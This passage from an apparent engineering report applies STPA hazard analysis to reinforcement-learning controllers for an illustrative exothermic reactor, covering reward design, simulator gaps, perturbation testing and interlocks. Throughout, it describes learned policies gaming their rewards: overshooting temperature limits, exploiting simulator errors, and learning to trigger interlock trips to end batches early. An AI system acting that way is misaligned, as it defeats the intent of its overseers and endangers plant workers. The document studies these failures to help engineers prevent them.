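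A designer of the illustrative reactor would probably remember to penalise high temperatures, but could more easily overlook H-2, a high amount of unreacted reactant. If the reward adds points for product and subtracts points for coolant use and departures from 90 °C, a policy can feed quickly into a slightly cool tank and lose very little reward. The designer could fix this by including in the reward the adiabatic temperature, the highest temperature the contents could reach if cooling failed completely. *Iterative Model-Learning Scheme via Gaussian Processes for Nonlinear Model Predictive Control* (2026) uses this quantity for a polymerisation reactor, also held at 90 °C. No instrument in the illustrative tank measures it, but a simulator can calculate it. The policy would still have to infer it from the readings it gets.

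Even a complete reward can lead a controller to run at or past a safety limit. When the polymerisation study optimised for profit, the best temperature stayed on its upper limit for most of the batch, much as in Bloor and colleagues' reactor. Optimisation tends to use up whatever margin the designer allows. When a penalty enforces the limit, crossing it can still raise the total reward. Bloor and colleagues' formula subtracts about 0.012 for one step at 430 K, on a scale where the best achievable batch scores 1. A policy would therefore increase its reward by overshooting once if that raised the product by more than 1.2% of the maximum.

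Analysts can do most of the check before operation on paper, by tracing every hazard on the STPA list to a term in the reward and asking how incurring the penalty could increase the total reward. They should also train a policy and look at the extreme conditions it produces, because a temperature like 560 K is easy to spot.

### Training that never reached the dangerous region

A penalty for unsafe states has no effect on a learned controller if training never visits those states. *Reinforcement Learning-based Control via Y-wise Affine Neural Networks (YANNs)* (2025) includes a simulated reactor, based on a real incident, that can run away at high temperatures. Crossing 480 K ended the training episode and added a penalty of 100,000. A standard learning algorithm crossed the limit at least once in each of its two trials, and the trial with many crossings produced the better controller. These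 crossings were harmless in simulation but would be accidents on a real plant.

Engineers can also train a controller on a plant's past records. Durkin, Stolte and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Deployment of Offline Reinforcement Learning via Input Convex Action Correction*, prefer this for chemical processes because accurate simulators are expensive and most processes don't have one. But the records mainly show what careful operators did. A working interlock makes data on dangerous conditions even scarcer, because it closes the feed at 110 °C and few records show what happens when the feed continues above that temperature.

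Durkin and colleagues explain why gaps in the records can be worse than simple ignorance. Many learning methods train a function Q(s, a) to estimate the total future reward from taking action a in state s. Each training step moves that estimate towards

r + γ max Q(s′, a′)

where r is the immediate reward, s′ is the next state and the maximum is over every possible next action a′, including actions nobody has tried. For untried actions the estimate is a guess. Some guesses are too high, and taking the maximum selects them. If no operator of the illustrative reactor ever fed at full rate into a tank at 70 °C, nothing in the records would contradict a high guess for doing so, and the trained policy might do exactly that (UCA-4).

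Some newer methods avoid scoring actions that are missing from the records. Durkin and colleagues tried one of these methods and also plain imitation of the recorded actions. They found that learned controllers could settle away from the target and perform worse close to it.

To check for gaps before operation, analysts can count the training examples in each hazardous row of the context table. They should also break test results down by region, as *Agentic Physical AI toward a Domain-Specific Foundation Model for Energy Systems* (2025) does for a learned nuclear reactor controller. With 10,000 training examples, the controller's success rate ranged from 76.5% where the task needed the most precision to 86.9% where it needed the least. With 100,000 examples, 95% of runs had an error of about 1% or less. More data helped there, but more ordinary batches would do little for a row that contains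 no examples.

### A simulator error that earns reward

Suppose the illustrative simulator assumes perfect stirring. In simulation, the policy can feed at the maximum rate early in the batch and finish sooner without penalty. In the real tank, the feed arrives faster than the stirrer can mix it, and unreacted reactant builds up (UCA-2). A hand-written controller might also be based on a model with this error, but its designer would have no particular reason to operate where the error is largest. Training searches for high scores, so it tends to produce policies that exploit any error that raises the score. If the simulator includes a working interlock, the policy might also learn to rely on its trips.

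The resulting behaviour can look clever. Adelard notes that AI systems sometimes reach their goals in ways their developers did not expect, and that these solutions can be very hard to tell from failures. The operators at Yokkaichi who telephoned to ask whether they could stop the AI had this difficulty. An early burst of feed, for example, might be a failure or an improvement that operators had been too cautious to try.

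Engineers can test whether a policy relies on errors in its simulator by running it in a second one, built by different people with different simplifications. If the score collapses, the policy probably depended on something specific to the first simulator. The engineers should also compare the simulator with plant measurements in the conditions the policy steers the plant into, because a good match under the old operators' settings may be irrelevant. *Measure the Sim-to-Real Gap* (2026) reports an extreme example from a test platform for connected devices, where an agent scored 1,061% above human level in simulation and 99% below it in the real system. The platform was not a process plant, and the figures do not separate exploited errors from ordinary inaccuracy, but they show that a high score in simulation does not guarantee good performance in the real system.

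### Decisions too far apart

The illustrative learned controller acts every 10 seconds, which is fast for a batch lasting several hours but can be too slow for a sudden temperature rise. Suppose the stirrer stops and then restarts, mixing a layer of unreacted feed into the hot contents all at once. If the temperature rises by 2 °C per second, starting just after the policy has acted, the contents go from 90 °C to 110 °C before it acts again. Any increase in cooling then comes too late (UCA-9), however well trained the policy is.

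Longer intervals are common in simulated benchmarks. *DEPLOY-RL* (2026) runs the Tennessee Eastman process, a standard simulated chemical plant, in three-minute steps. A long interval can also hide the problem from testers. Bloor and colleagues apply their temperature penalty to the state after each of the eight steps, so a temperature that crossed the limit and returned within one step would go unpenalized.

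Engineers can calculate whether a controller will respond too slowly without examining its policy. They add up the decision interval, the communication delay and the time the valve takes to move, then compare the total with the fastest event the reactor could produce. Any simulation used to confirm the result must use time steps much shorter than the decision interval. Training with realistic delays, which *The Sim-to-Real Gap of Foundation Model Agents* (2026) describes, can make a policy tolerate slow valves, but it cannot make a controller that decides every 10 seconds respond within two seconds.

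### Fouling, a weaker catalyst and a drifting sensor

All of these causes are present on the first day of operation, though only an unusual batch may reveal them. Other causes arise later. *Reinforcement Learning in High-Energy Physics* (2026) makes the same distinction for particle accelerators, where a simulator may misrepresent the machine from the start, and then temperature, radiation damage and mechanical settling gradually change the machine while the simulator stays the same.

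In the illustrative reactor, scale on the cooling jacket would lead the policy to send too little coolant (UCA-7). If the temperature sensor drifts upwards and reads 3 °C high, the policy holds the tank at 87 °C instead of 90 °C. The reaction slows, and more reactant builds up than the policy was trained for (UCA-8).

A weaker catalyst is harder to notice. Let n be the amount of unreacted reactant, F the feed rate and k the fraction of n that reacts per minute. The amount stops changing when the reaction uses up reactant as fast as it arrives:

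F = kn, so n = F / k

If a new catalyst is half as active, the rate constant k halves and the amount of unreacted reactant in the tank, n, doubles. Once the tank has settled, the reaction again consumes the feed at rate F, so it gives off heat at the same rate as before. Temperature, feed and coolant flow all return to their usual values, even though n has doubled. A policy that does not respond to the brief dip in heat during the changeover will keep feeding as before.

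Engineers can test for such changes before operation if somebody has listed them. They can run the policy with a range of jacket conditions, catalyst activities and sensor errors to find where it first becomes unsafe. *DEPLOY-RL* automates this kind of search. For papermaking it varies sensor noise, delay and drift, and for the Tennessee Eastman plant it combines 21 standard disturbances with noise and sticking valves. It starts from 50 test conditions and has a search budget of 200.

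How long a variation lasts also matters. Bloor and colleagues imitate changes in catalyst activity and mixing by multiplying their reaction rates by random factors, about two-thirds of which lie between 0.46 and 1.52. The range is wide, but the factors change at every step and average 1. A weak catalyst stays weak for the whole batch, so a policy that copes with these fluctuations may still fail when the catalyst is weak.

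*Position* (2026) argues that because of changes like these, including worn hardware, policies should keep learning after deployment. That might help with a fouled jacket, which affects the temperature reading the controller receives. It would help less with the weaker catalyst, because the readings would barely change. Adelard's objection to controllers that keep learning would also apply.

### A nuclear reactor controller on 1,000 new runs

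*Structured Representation Learning for Behavior Cloning* (2026) reports failure rates for a learned process controller. Beja-Battais, Grossetête and Vayatis, of the reactor manufacturer Framatome and Université Paris-Saclay, simulated a pressurised-water reactor whose output follows electricity demand. The controller adjusts the amount of neutron-absorbing boron in the cooling water and must keep the power distribution between the top and bottom of the core within a strict limit.

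An existing controller does this by solving an optimisation problem at every step, which is slow. Four networks learned to imitate it from 260 simulated 48-hour runs, followed by 100 more runs for each network. In 1,000 new 48-hour test runs, the original controller always stayed within the limit, while the networks on their own broke it in 2.2% to 7.8% of runs. If real operation resembled the test, even the best network would break the limit about once every three months.

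A network's average accuracy was a poor guide to its safety. The network that imitated the original controller most closely broke the limit in 4.7% of runs, while a slightly less accurate one broke it in 2.2%. When the networks only supplied a starting guess for the original optimiser, three of the four combinations stayed within the limit in every run, and the fourth stayed within it in 99.6% of runs.

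Beja-Battais and colleagues say that their test changed the demand and the behaviour of xenon, a neutron-absorbing fission product, but not the plant. So the networks failed in new situations on the same simulated reactor, without worn equipment or drifting sensors. The study does not measure how much worse they would do on a changed plant, so 2.2% can't be taken as an upper limit.

### Adelard's "AI pathologies"

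More generally, Adelard says unexpected AI behaviour can be a plain failure, which is more likely with inputs that are rare in the training data, such as those produced when a connected component breaks. It can also happen when people state requirements badly or understand them differently, so the system does what they asked for but produces an unwanted outcome.

Adelard's hazard analysis arranges these problems like a medical diagnosis. A *cause* is a weakness in the data, algorithm or software left by development or assurance. The *pathology* is the unwanted behaviour, and a *symptom* is something an operator or another system could observe. In the illustrative reactor, the cause might be a simulator that did not model fouled jackets, the pathology too little cooling, and the symptom a slowly rising temperature. Adelard warns that some pathologies have no distinguishable symptom, and the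 case of the weaker catalyst is close to that.

Adelard gives hallucination, confirmation bias and data drift as examples of pathologies. The first two fit chatbots better than valve controllers. Data drift is a change in the incoming data, so in Adelard's scheme it looks more like a cause than a behaviour.

A four-phase process links AI pathologies to risk assessment. Analysts first set the boundary of the system, which may include its development and the people around it, and consult the literature on known problems. They then model the system from several viewpoints, including the control relationships of STAMP. Next, they apply guide words to the models, as in a HAZOP, to find where a pathology could cause harm and how likely it is. Finally, they decide which risks are acceptable and when to repeat the analysis. Guide words for AI pathologies don't exist yet, and Adelard recommends research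 to develop them. Until they are available, a team could work through the causes in the reactor example for each UCA.

Estimating likelihood is harder. Adelard accepts that an AI component's failures are systematic in principle, but considers it more practical to treat them as random because nobody can describe all the inputs that trigger them. Leveson and Thomas reject treating software failures in general as random. For the reactor, it might be reasonable if dangerous inputs arrived independently from one batch to the next. But a fouled jacket or a weak catalyst carries over to the next batch, so a policy that fails once because of it will probably fail again.

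## Must the analysis look inside the learned controller?

To explain the reactor's unsafe control actions, analysts have to study how engineers trained the policy. Researchers who have tried STPA on machine learning disagree about how much further the analysis should go. Some draw the learned component as a single box, like any other controller. Some extend the diagram into the training process and the layers of the network. Others replace the diagram with phases of operation and look for loss scenarios by experiment.

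### The policy as a single box

Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024), in *From Silos to Systems*, applied STPA to a linear regression that warns doctors of sepsis in premature babies, a reinforcement-learning controller for an insulin pump, and text-to-image models that artists use for storyboards. They found the steps of STPA worked for all three with a few adaptations, which they wrote up as a guideline, PHASE (Process-oriented Hazard Analysis for AI Systems).

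The insulin pump is the most like a process plant of these systems. A sensor measures the patient's glucose, the learned controller sets the size and time of each dose, and the pump delivers it without anyone's approval. The hazards are overdosing and underdosing. The analysts found 17 unsafe control actions (UCAs) and 7 loss scenarios. Five of the scenarios involve the pump or the sensor, such as a damaged tube or a sensor that samples at the wrong rate, and would apply equally to a pump with a hand-written program. The other two are a badly designed reward and "improper design and training" of the algorithm.

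An entry like "improper design and training" is too vague to be of much use, as is "wrong output" in an FMEA. But Rismani and colleagues also drew a second control structure, in which the developer is the controller and the model is the controlled process. The developer's control actions include writing the reward, building the training environment, choosing the model's inputs and deciding when to evaluate it. Analysts can go through the four types of unsafe control action for each of these. This produces more specific loss scenarios, such as a reward that favours a quick fall in glucose over the patient's long-term health, or a training environment that leaves out some groups of patients.

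A similar diagram for the illustrative reactor would include the engineers who train the policy, the chemists who choose the catalyst and the operators who run the batches. Rismani and colleagues often found that feedback between teams was missing. The chemists might, for example, switch to a less active catalyst without telling the engineers, whose simulator still models the old one. The policy would then feed too fast (UCA-2), and an analyst who studied only the network would not find out why.

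PHASE also allows a component to change roles. The sepsis warning is only feedback to a doctor who is free to ignore it, but it acts as a controller if the hospital requires doctors to follow it. The same applies when operators type in a policy's recommended valve positions, as they did at Yokkaichi before the policy took direct control. If they can't realistically refuse, the diagram should show the policy as the controller.

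Rismani and colleagues add loss scenarios for systems that change after an update or retraining, which they think conventional STPA tends to miss.

These case studies are good evidence that an analyst can carry out STPA on a learned system, but weaker evidence that the analyst will find the important hazards. The lead author did the analyses and checked the hazards against the literature and with experts. Unlike the NRC trial, the case studies did not test the method on systems with known, hidden flaws. The insulin controller was still a research project, so the analysts did not consider how it would operate in practice. Rismani and colleagues acknowledge that three cases cannot represent all of AI and that the results depend on the analyst's choices.

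The effort required seems modest. For the text-to-image models, the lead author spent 10 to 12 hours on each of three stages, from data processing to use by artists. At that rate, two analyses of the reactor, one of its operation and one of its training, would take about three working days. This excludes the time needed to gather information, which for the text-to-image models involved eight interviews and a workshop with 15 participants.

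Hong, Timperley and Kästner (2025), in *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design*, also treat the learned model as an unreliable part of a larger system. They used a language model to reduce the work. For an app that recommends hiking trails, it produced 1,159 hazards in a few minutes for less than $2. With human supervision, they merged these into 50, far more than the seven to ten that Leveson and Thomas recommend, and somebody still had to decide which ones mattered.

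### Training stages and network layers

Qi and colleagues surveyed 31 papers, published between 2015 and 2023, that applied STPA to learning systems. Most of the systems were vehicles, ships or robots, and none was a chemical plant. Only two papers modelled development as well as operation, and none divided a component into smaller parts. Qi and colleagues object that most of these analyses leave out training, and that they treat the network as one component when the cause of a bad output may lie in a particular layer. PHASE, which came later, covers training but still treats the network as one component.

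Their own method, DeepSTPA, extends the control structure in both directions. They demonstrate it on a car's automatic emergency braking. The controller is a deep Q-network, a neural network that computes the estimate Q(s, a) for each available action, and the system normally picks the action with the highest estimate.

Ordinary STPA shows that the controller may fail to give the correct braking signal. Qi and colleagues trace this failure back through development and add two possible developer errors: writing an incomplete reward and choosing the wrong training settings. They then add two possible problems inside the network. A convolutional layer, which scans its input through a small window, may lose detail if the window is too large or moves in steps that are too big. The highest Q estimate may also differ from the true maximum.

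They list possible reasons for the error in Q, including poor performance on new data, trying too few alternative actions during training, and rewards that come too rarely to learn from. Their remedies include more varied training data, a better balance between trying new actions and repeating good ones, replaying past experience, and extra rewards for partial progress.

The entries about layers do not fit Leveson and Thomas's definition of a UCA, because they name neither a command to the brakes nor a situation on the road. An oversized window is a possible cause of a UCA. *A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems* (2022) would be a better source of vocabulary here. It uses the term "latent hazard" for problems, such as wrongly labelled data, that cannot lead directly to an accident. The distinction between a UCA and its causes matters when analysts turn their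 findings into constraints. Engineers can test "the controller must brake when a collision is near", but they cannot test "the window must not be too large" without testing the braking to find out how large is too large.

The remedies are general advice for training almost any deep Q-network. Two of them concern exploration and replay, which were already in Qi and colleagues' diagram.

Qi and colleagues rate STPA as finding hazards "partially" and DeepSTPA as finding them "comprehensively". They also rate DeepSTPA as higher in cost and difficulty. They do not support these ratings with measured braking failures or hours of work. A method that adds boxes to the diagram will nearly always produce more entries, as they more or less acknowledge. The comparison does not show that any of the extra entries describes something that would make a real car brake wrongly.

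On the illustrative reactor, the part of DeepSTPA that covers training would add much the same as PHASE's diagram of the developer. The part that covers layers would probably add little, because the policy receives a few numbers rather than camera images and may have no convolutional layer. Errors in Q would still matter if the training method uses Q estimates, since an overestimate for feeding at full rate into a cold tank leads to UCA-4. But engineers can look for such errors without a diagram of the layers, by starting simulated batches in cold tanks and comparing the Q estimates with the rewards the policy earns.

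A full analysis of the layers would need a machine-learning specialist, and the team would have to repeat it whenever the network's design changed.

### A drone tested phase by phase

In *RL-STPA*, Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues (2026) argue that a policy's decision-making is spread across its network, so analysts cannot isolate the logic behind one control action. Analysing every combination of state and action would take too much computation. They therefore keep STPA's losses and hazards but replace the control structure with the phases of a mission and use experiments to find loss scenarios.

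Their example is a simulated drone that delivers a package in a forest. It has to stay at least 0.25 metres from obstacles and put the package down within half a metre of the target. The hazards are coming too close to an obstacle, failing to reach the destination, and failing to recover from an excessive manoeuvre.

The researchers trained one policy for the whole mission, over 20 million time steps. They then studied successful flights and divided the mission into three subtasks: take-off and navigation, obstacle avoidance, and descent and landing. The division affects only the testing, so the policy can still learn behaviour that spans several phases. The published results cover obstacle avoidance, where the drone starts a fixed distance from a tree and has to reach a point the same distance beyond it.

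Next, they treated obstacle avoidance as a single control action and applied the four types of UCA. The drone might not avoid an obstacle in its path, might swerve when there is no obstacle, might react too late, or might turn too weakly to keep a safe distance.

To find out when these things happen, they used perturbation testing, which means changing the test conditions step by step and repeating the run. The method allows for noisy or delayed sensors, sluggish motors, fog and moving obstacles, among other changes. For the drone, the researchers report tests of wind and of a cluster of trees, with 20 runs per condition:

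| Obstacle | Wind speed | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| One tree | None | 100% |
| One tree | 2.25 m/s | 100% |
| One tree | 4.5 m/s | 95% |
| One tree | 9 m/s | 55% |
| One tree | 18 m/s | 40% |
| Three trees | None | 90% |

Senczyszyn and colleagues attribute the failures mainly to turns of the wrong strength, based on the flight paths. With three trees, the drone turned too weakly. In a 9 m/s wind, it sometimes turned too weakly and sometimes too hard. This does not explain why the network produced those turns, and the researchers acknowledge that they can find correlations between conditions and failures more easily than causes.

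A run could also count as a success when the drone came too close to an obstacle, which is the first hazard on the researchers' list. Even in still air with one tree, where every run succeeded, the drone broke the 0.25-metre limit.

They conclude that the drone is safe to deploy in conditions close to its training, with obstacles of the same size and wind up to 4.5 m/s. But one run in 20 failed at that wind speed. The operating requirements limit speed, separation and delivery accuracy, but not how often the drone may fail, so it is unclear why a 95% success rate should count as safe.

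The final step is to retrain the policy and test it again. Senczyszyn and colleagues added training stages with increasing wind, each lasting 3 million time steps, and a penalty for flying too close to obstacles. They leave the results for future work, citing lack of space, so their case doesn't yet show that the method can correct the weakness it found.

The drone also has no separate interlock, so nothing else in the example stops it if the policy steers towards a tree. The tests therefore don't show how a policy behaves alongside an interlock.

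### What 20 successful runs can prove

A perfect record over 20 runs sounds reassuring, but it is a small sample. Suppose a policy has the same probability p of failing in every run, and the runs are independent. The probability of n successes in a row is

(1 − p)ⁿ

To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably consistent with a perfect record, engineers commonly set this probability to 5%:

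(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For n = 20, p is 1 − 0.861, or about 14%. At 95% confidence, 20 successes in 20 runs are consistent with a failure rate of up to about one in seven. A policy that failed more often than that would have less than a 5% chance of completing 20 runs without a failure.

*Zero-failure testing of binary classifiers* (2024) describes this approach as well established and typically used in mechanical and electrical engineering. Rearranging the formula gives the number of consecutive successes needed for a chosen limit. It takes 59 successes to show that the failure rate is below 5%, 299 for 1% and 2,995 for 0.1%.

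When some runs fail, engineers can use a more general version, the Clopper-Pearson bound. This is the value of p at which the chance of seeing that many failures or fewer is 5%. For the drone at 4.5 m/s, with one failure in 20 runs, the bound is about 22%. *CORE-RL* (2026) applies this method to learned policies under sensor and action noise. It accepts a policy only if the bound is at or below a preset limit, such as 5%. The drone would exceed that limit in every condition tested, including still air.

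Small samples are enough to reveal large effects. A drop from 20 successes to 11, as in the 9 m/s wind, is very unlikely to be due to chance. The result for three trees is much less clear. If three trees were no harder than one, two failures in the 40 still-air runs would both fall in the three-tree group about a quarter of the time.

Repeated testing and retraining can also make a policy look better than it is. A policy that fails in 10% of runs has a 12% chance of passing a 20-run test that allows no failures. If engineers train ten such policies and test each one, there is about a 73% chance that at least one will pass. They should therefore choose the policy first and then test it on a new set of runs. If it fails and they retrain it, they need another new set.

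The calculation also assumes that the tests resemble operation. *How Generalizable Is My Behavior Cloning Policy?* (2024) uses similar statistics to estimate a lower limit on a policy's success rate in a new environment from as few runs there as possible. Engineers might be able to collect those runs for a drone in a forest. Overfilling a real reactor 299 times would be unsafe, so evidence about the most dangerous conditions has to come from a simulator, and running more simulated batches doesn't correct errors in the simulator.

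### Perturbation tests on the reactor

The illustrative reactor doesn't need RL-STPA's replacement for the control structure, because the UCA table already lists when each of the policy's two commands is unsafe. RL-STPA's experiments would be more useful, because they could show how often a particular policy feeds while unreacted reactant is high, and under which conditions.

Engineers could divide a batch into warming up, feeding and finishing, but they would need to choose the starting conditions for each test carefully. The drone began every run at a fixed distance from the tree. If every test of the finishing phase likewise began with a normal amount of unreacted reactant, the tests would miss any build-up from the feeding phase. At least some should begin with the tank as the policy left it at the end of feeding, and others with more unreacted reactant than that.

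They would also need to count hazards, which the simulator can record, as failures even when the batch ends well. A batch that finishes at 90 °C after carrying a high amount of unreacted reactant for an hour has still been in H-2, just as the drone flew too close to trees in runs that succeeded.

The number of runs grows quickly. Suppose the engineers test five levels each of catalyst activity, stirring, jacket fouling and sensor error. That makes 5⁴ = 625 combinations, and 299 runs of each come to 186,875 simulated batches. At one second per batch, these would take a little over two days on one processor. If a detailed simulator needed ten minutes per batch, they would take about three and a half years, or about two weeks on 100 processors.

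Running 299 batches spread randomly over the 625 combinations would save time, but it would probably miss a single combination in which the policy always fails, such as a weak catalyst together with poor stirring. If none of the 299 failed, the engineers could claim an average failure rate below 1%, yet a plant with that catalyst and a worn stirrer could still fail in every batch. The full grid would catch this case, although it too covers only the factors that somebody thought to vary.

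### Deciding how far to look

Some hazards require more inspection of the learned controller than others. *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021), which covers aircraft, trains and cars, proposes that a learned model can remain a black box if the safety assessment places no requirement on it. If the uncertainty about the model is well above the acceptable risk, the system needs a safeguard that does not depend on the model.

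For the reactor, analysts can apply this test to one UCA at a time. The interlock does not prevent UCA-2 below 110 °C, so in the current design the policy itself has to avoid that action. The team therefore needs to examine the reward, the simulator and the training data, and then run the perturbation tests. Studying the policy's individual layers would be worthwhile if a test revealed a failure that the reward, simulator and training data could not explain.

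The engineers could also remove the requirement from the policy by fitting the smaller feed pump considered earlier. They could size it using n = F/k, where F is the feed rate, k is the reaction rate, and n is the amount of unreacted reactant once the tank settles. They would take the lowest k they expected from a weak catalyst or poor stirring, and choose a maximum F that kept n below the dangerous level. As long as k stayed above that value, no feed command from the policy could cause H-2 at the normal operating temperature. The team would then have to justify its lowest value of k, which a laboratory can measure, and batches would take longer.

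## How can a learned controller and a working interlock cause an accident together?

The engineers who chose the 110 °C limit for the illustrative reactor had to assume how much unreacted reactant the tank would hold at the moment of a trip and how fast its temperature would be rising. They would have based both assumptions on laboratory tests and on batches that followed a written recipe. A learned controller does not follow a recipe, so it can bring the tank to 110 °C with more reactant in it, or heating up faster, than the engineers allowed for, even when every sensor, valve and computer works correctly.

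### Too much reactant at the moment of the trip

Masaryk University (2020), in lecture slides on thermal safety, gives a formula for the highest temperature a reaction can reach if cooling fails:

highest temperature = T + X·ΔT

T is the temperature when cooling fails. X is the fraction of the batch's reactant that is in the tank and has not yet reacted. ΔT is how much the temperature would rise if the whole batch reacted at once without cooling.

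Suppose ΔT is 150 °C for the illustrative reactor. If the interlock trips at 110 °C with X = 0.10, the contents can reach 110 + 0.10 × 150 = 125 °C, which is below the 130 °C at which they decompose. With X = 0.30, they can reach 155 °C. The interlock closes the valve in both cases, but only the first tank is safe. For a trip at 110 °C, the limit on X is 20/150, or about 0.13.

The formula is optimistic in some ways. Techniques de l'Ingénieur's *Glossary* says it applies only if the feed stops immediately and counts only the heat of the main reaction. At 155 °C, decomposition would add its own heat, so the temperature would keep rising. Real decomposition also has no sharp starting point. The Masaryk slides compare the formula's result with the temperature at which decomposition would take 24 hours to reach its maximum rate. They say pressure relief is very unlikely to help in the worst class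 of process, where loss of control triggers decomposition.

Lowering the trip limit would do little to protect the overfilled tank. As the contents heat up without cooling, T rises and X falls, but T + X·ΔT stays the same. The tank that tripped at 110 °C with X = 0.30 would have had X = 0.43 at 90 °C, and 90 + 0.43 × 150 is also about 155 °C. An interlock set to 100 °C would close the valve sooner, but it would keep out only the small amount of feed that entered as the tank heated from 100 °C to 110 °C.

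A policy could reach such a state by feeding quickly into a cool tank. In a batch that takes three hours to feed, 80 minutes of feeding with hardly any reaction would bring X to about 0.44. Operators who wait for the tank to warm up would never do this, so the engineers may have had no reason to plan for it. *Investigation into Maximum Temperature of Synthesis Reaction and Accumulation* notes that even at constant temperature, the largest build-up in a semi-batch reactor depends partly on operating conditions. The learned controller sets those conditions, so replacing the controller can invalidate a safety calculation even if the chemistry and equipment stay the same.

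Fast production and high accumulation often occur together. In *Optimal control of batch processes via a deterministic Q-learning method*, ElMezain, Saleh and colleagues (2019) trained a controller to finish a simulated semi-batch reaction in the shortest time. They limited the temperature the reactor could reach after a cooling failure. At constant temperature, this is equivalent to limiting the concentration of the fed reactant, and their batch starts at that limit.

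Including such a limit in training doesn't guarantee that a policy will obey it. Brandner and Lucia (2025), in *Optimizing Operation Recipes with Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Interpretable Control*, simulated an industrial polymerisation reactor with several constraints, including one on the temperature the reactor could reach without cooling. They trained 288 policies to control the feed and cooling directly, with a high penalty for breaking a constraint. Only 58 finished all 50 test batches, and only two of those broke constraints in fewer than 5% of the states they visited. The best one still broke them in 1.54%.

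Brandner and Lucia had better results when the policy could only adjust a recipe. The recipe had three phases and 14 settings, such as how quickly to increase the feed and what temperature to hold, and ordinary control loops handled the rest. These policies broke no constraints in the test batches and finished on average more than an hour sooner than a manually tuned recipe. By the calculation used earlier for the drone, 50 batches without a violation are still consistent with a failure rate of up to about 6%. The policy also chooses its settings phase by phase, so it cannot change the planned feed if stirring deteriorates during a phase.

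The interlock could also trip on a different variable. Using the heat calculation suggested earlier, it could estimate X and close the feed when T + X·ΔT approached 130 °C, even if the tank was still at 90 °C. But late in a batch, when 85% of the reactant has reacted, a 5% error in the measured heat changes the calculated temperature by about 6 °C. Engineers would have to set the limit lower to allow for this, which would cause more needless trips. The calculation also needs extra flow and temperature sensors, whose failures would count towards the interlock's PFD. An instrument that measured concentration directly would avoid the heat calculation, but ElMezain and colleagues describe such sensors as not yet readily available in production.

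### A temperature that rises too fast

Suppose the example interlock takes 20 seconds to sense the temperature and close the valve, and its trip limit is 20 °C below the decomposition temperature. If the temperature rises by 0.2 °C per second, it goes 4 °C past the trip limit before the valve closes. At 1.2 °C per second it goes 24 °C past the limit, so the contents are at 134 °C by the time the feed stops, 4 °C above the decomposition temperature. The interlock is fast enough only if the temperature rises by less than 1 °C per second.

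Nearly all the heat in the faster rise must come from reactant that was already in the tank, because heating the contents by 24 °C takes at least 0.16 of the batch's reactant, and a three-hour feed delivers only about 0.002 in 20 seconds. Both accidents therefore start with a build-up, but the speed of the reaction determines whether cooling can still help. For example, a tank that trips with X = 0.20 could reach 140 °C without cooling. At 0.2 °C per second, it would take 100 seconds to rise from 110 °C to 130 °C, and a working jacket might remove enough heat in that time, but the same rise would take only 17 seconds at 1.2 °C per second.

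A policy could cause the faster rise while correcting a low tank temperature. It reduces the coolant to bring the contents back to 90 °C. As the contents warm, the reaction speeds up and releases more heat, which speeds it up further. The correction would be routine if the tank held a normal amount of reactant.

The interlock could also trip on the rate of temperature rise, which would let it act sooner. But if noise makes one reading 0.5 °C higher than the reading a second earlier, the temperature appears to be rising at 0.5 °C per second. Averaging over ten seconds would remove most of the noise but use up half of the interlock's present response time.

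The more reliable solution is to prevent the build-up by limiting the feed rate, for example with the smaller pump considered earlier, although halving the maximum rate would turn a three-hour feed into a six-hour one. *A Theory-Guided Advanced Regulatory Control Synthesis for Cooling-Limited Exothermic Semi-Batch Reactors (2026)* describes a more flexible approach, in which ordinary control logic reduces the supply of reactant when the cooling system is near its limit. This would lose less production, but it would not necessarily protect the cool tank. A cool tank gives off little heat, so the cooling system has plenty of spare capacity while the reactant builds up.

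### Published analyses with a shutdown system

Kim and Lundteigen (2018), in *Application of STPA to Subsea Systems*, analysed an undersea gas compressor that has separate control and shutdown systems. They found 129 unsafe control actions, of which 66 could damage the compressor and 18 could lead to a gas leak.

Kim and Lundteigen's worked example concerns a valve that drains liquid from a vessel called a scrubber. When the liquid level is high, the control system might fail to open the valve because the level sensor has drifted or lost power, a wire has broken, or the control logic is wrong. To prevent errors in the logic, they require engineers to test it fully during commissioning. Engineers might be able to do that for a rule with a few conditions, but they could not test every combination of readings that a policy might receive. The example also treats the unsafe action as the result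 of a fault, but the overfilled reactor has no fault.

The two systems can also interact through the operator's shutdown command, which in Kim and Lundteigen's diagram passes through the control system on its way to the shutdown system. If engineers put a learned controller in the control system, they would have to keep that command on a path the policy could not affect.

The most closely related analysis of a neural network comes from aviation. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues, 2022) applies STPA to a planned flight test in which a neural network would fly one aircraft into formation with another. A run-time monitor would correct commands that could lead to a collision or take the aircraft out of the test area. Separate safety trips could turn off both the network and the monitor, and a safety pilot could take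 over at any time.

Those trips disconnect the learned controller and restore the aircraft's ordinary handling. The reactor's interlock closes the feed but leaves the policy controlling the coolant and still sending feed commands to the closed pipe. The policy's next actions depend on whether its training included trips.

### Training with the interlock in the simulator

If the simulator includes the interlock, the policy can learn to cause trips. Suppose the reward is −1 for every minute a batch takes, to encourage speed, and a trip ends the simulated batch. Without discounting, a normal 120-minute batch scores −120, while a batch that trips after 20 minutes scores −20. The policy therefore learns to overheat the tank as soon as it can. To make this trip score worse than a full batch, the designers must add a trip penalty of more than 100.

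Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues warn about this in *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance* (2022). In one of their simulated tasks, the policy had to keep a pendulum upright, and the simulation ended if the pendulum fell too far. They added 5 points to the reward at every step so that most rewards would be positive and the policy would gain by continuing.

A penalty slightly above 100 is enough to stop the policy from tripping every batch, but not to stop it from taking risks. Suppose aggressive feeding shortens a successful batch to 110 minutes but trips the interlock with probability p, again after 20 minutes. With a penalty of 200, the average score is

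−110(1 − p) − 220p = −110 − 110p

which is better than −120 as long as p is below about 9%. The policy would therefore accept a trip in one batch out of 11 to save ten minutes in the others. Raising the penalty to 1,000 reduces this to about one in 90. To get it down to one in 10,000, the penalty would have to be about 100,000, and the training program would see so few trips that it would have trouble learning what causes them.

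The designers could instead continue the simulation after a trip and subtract reward for the time needed to cool the tank, restart and finish the batch. The reward would then reflect the production lost to a trip, but not the danger of relying on an interlock that sometimes fails, so some penalty for the trip itself would still be necessary.

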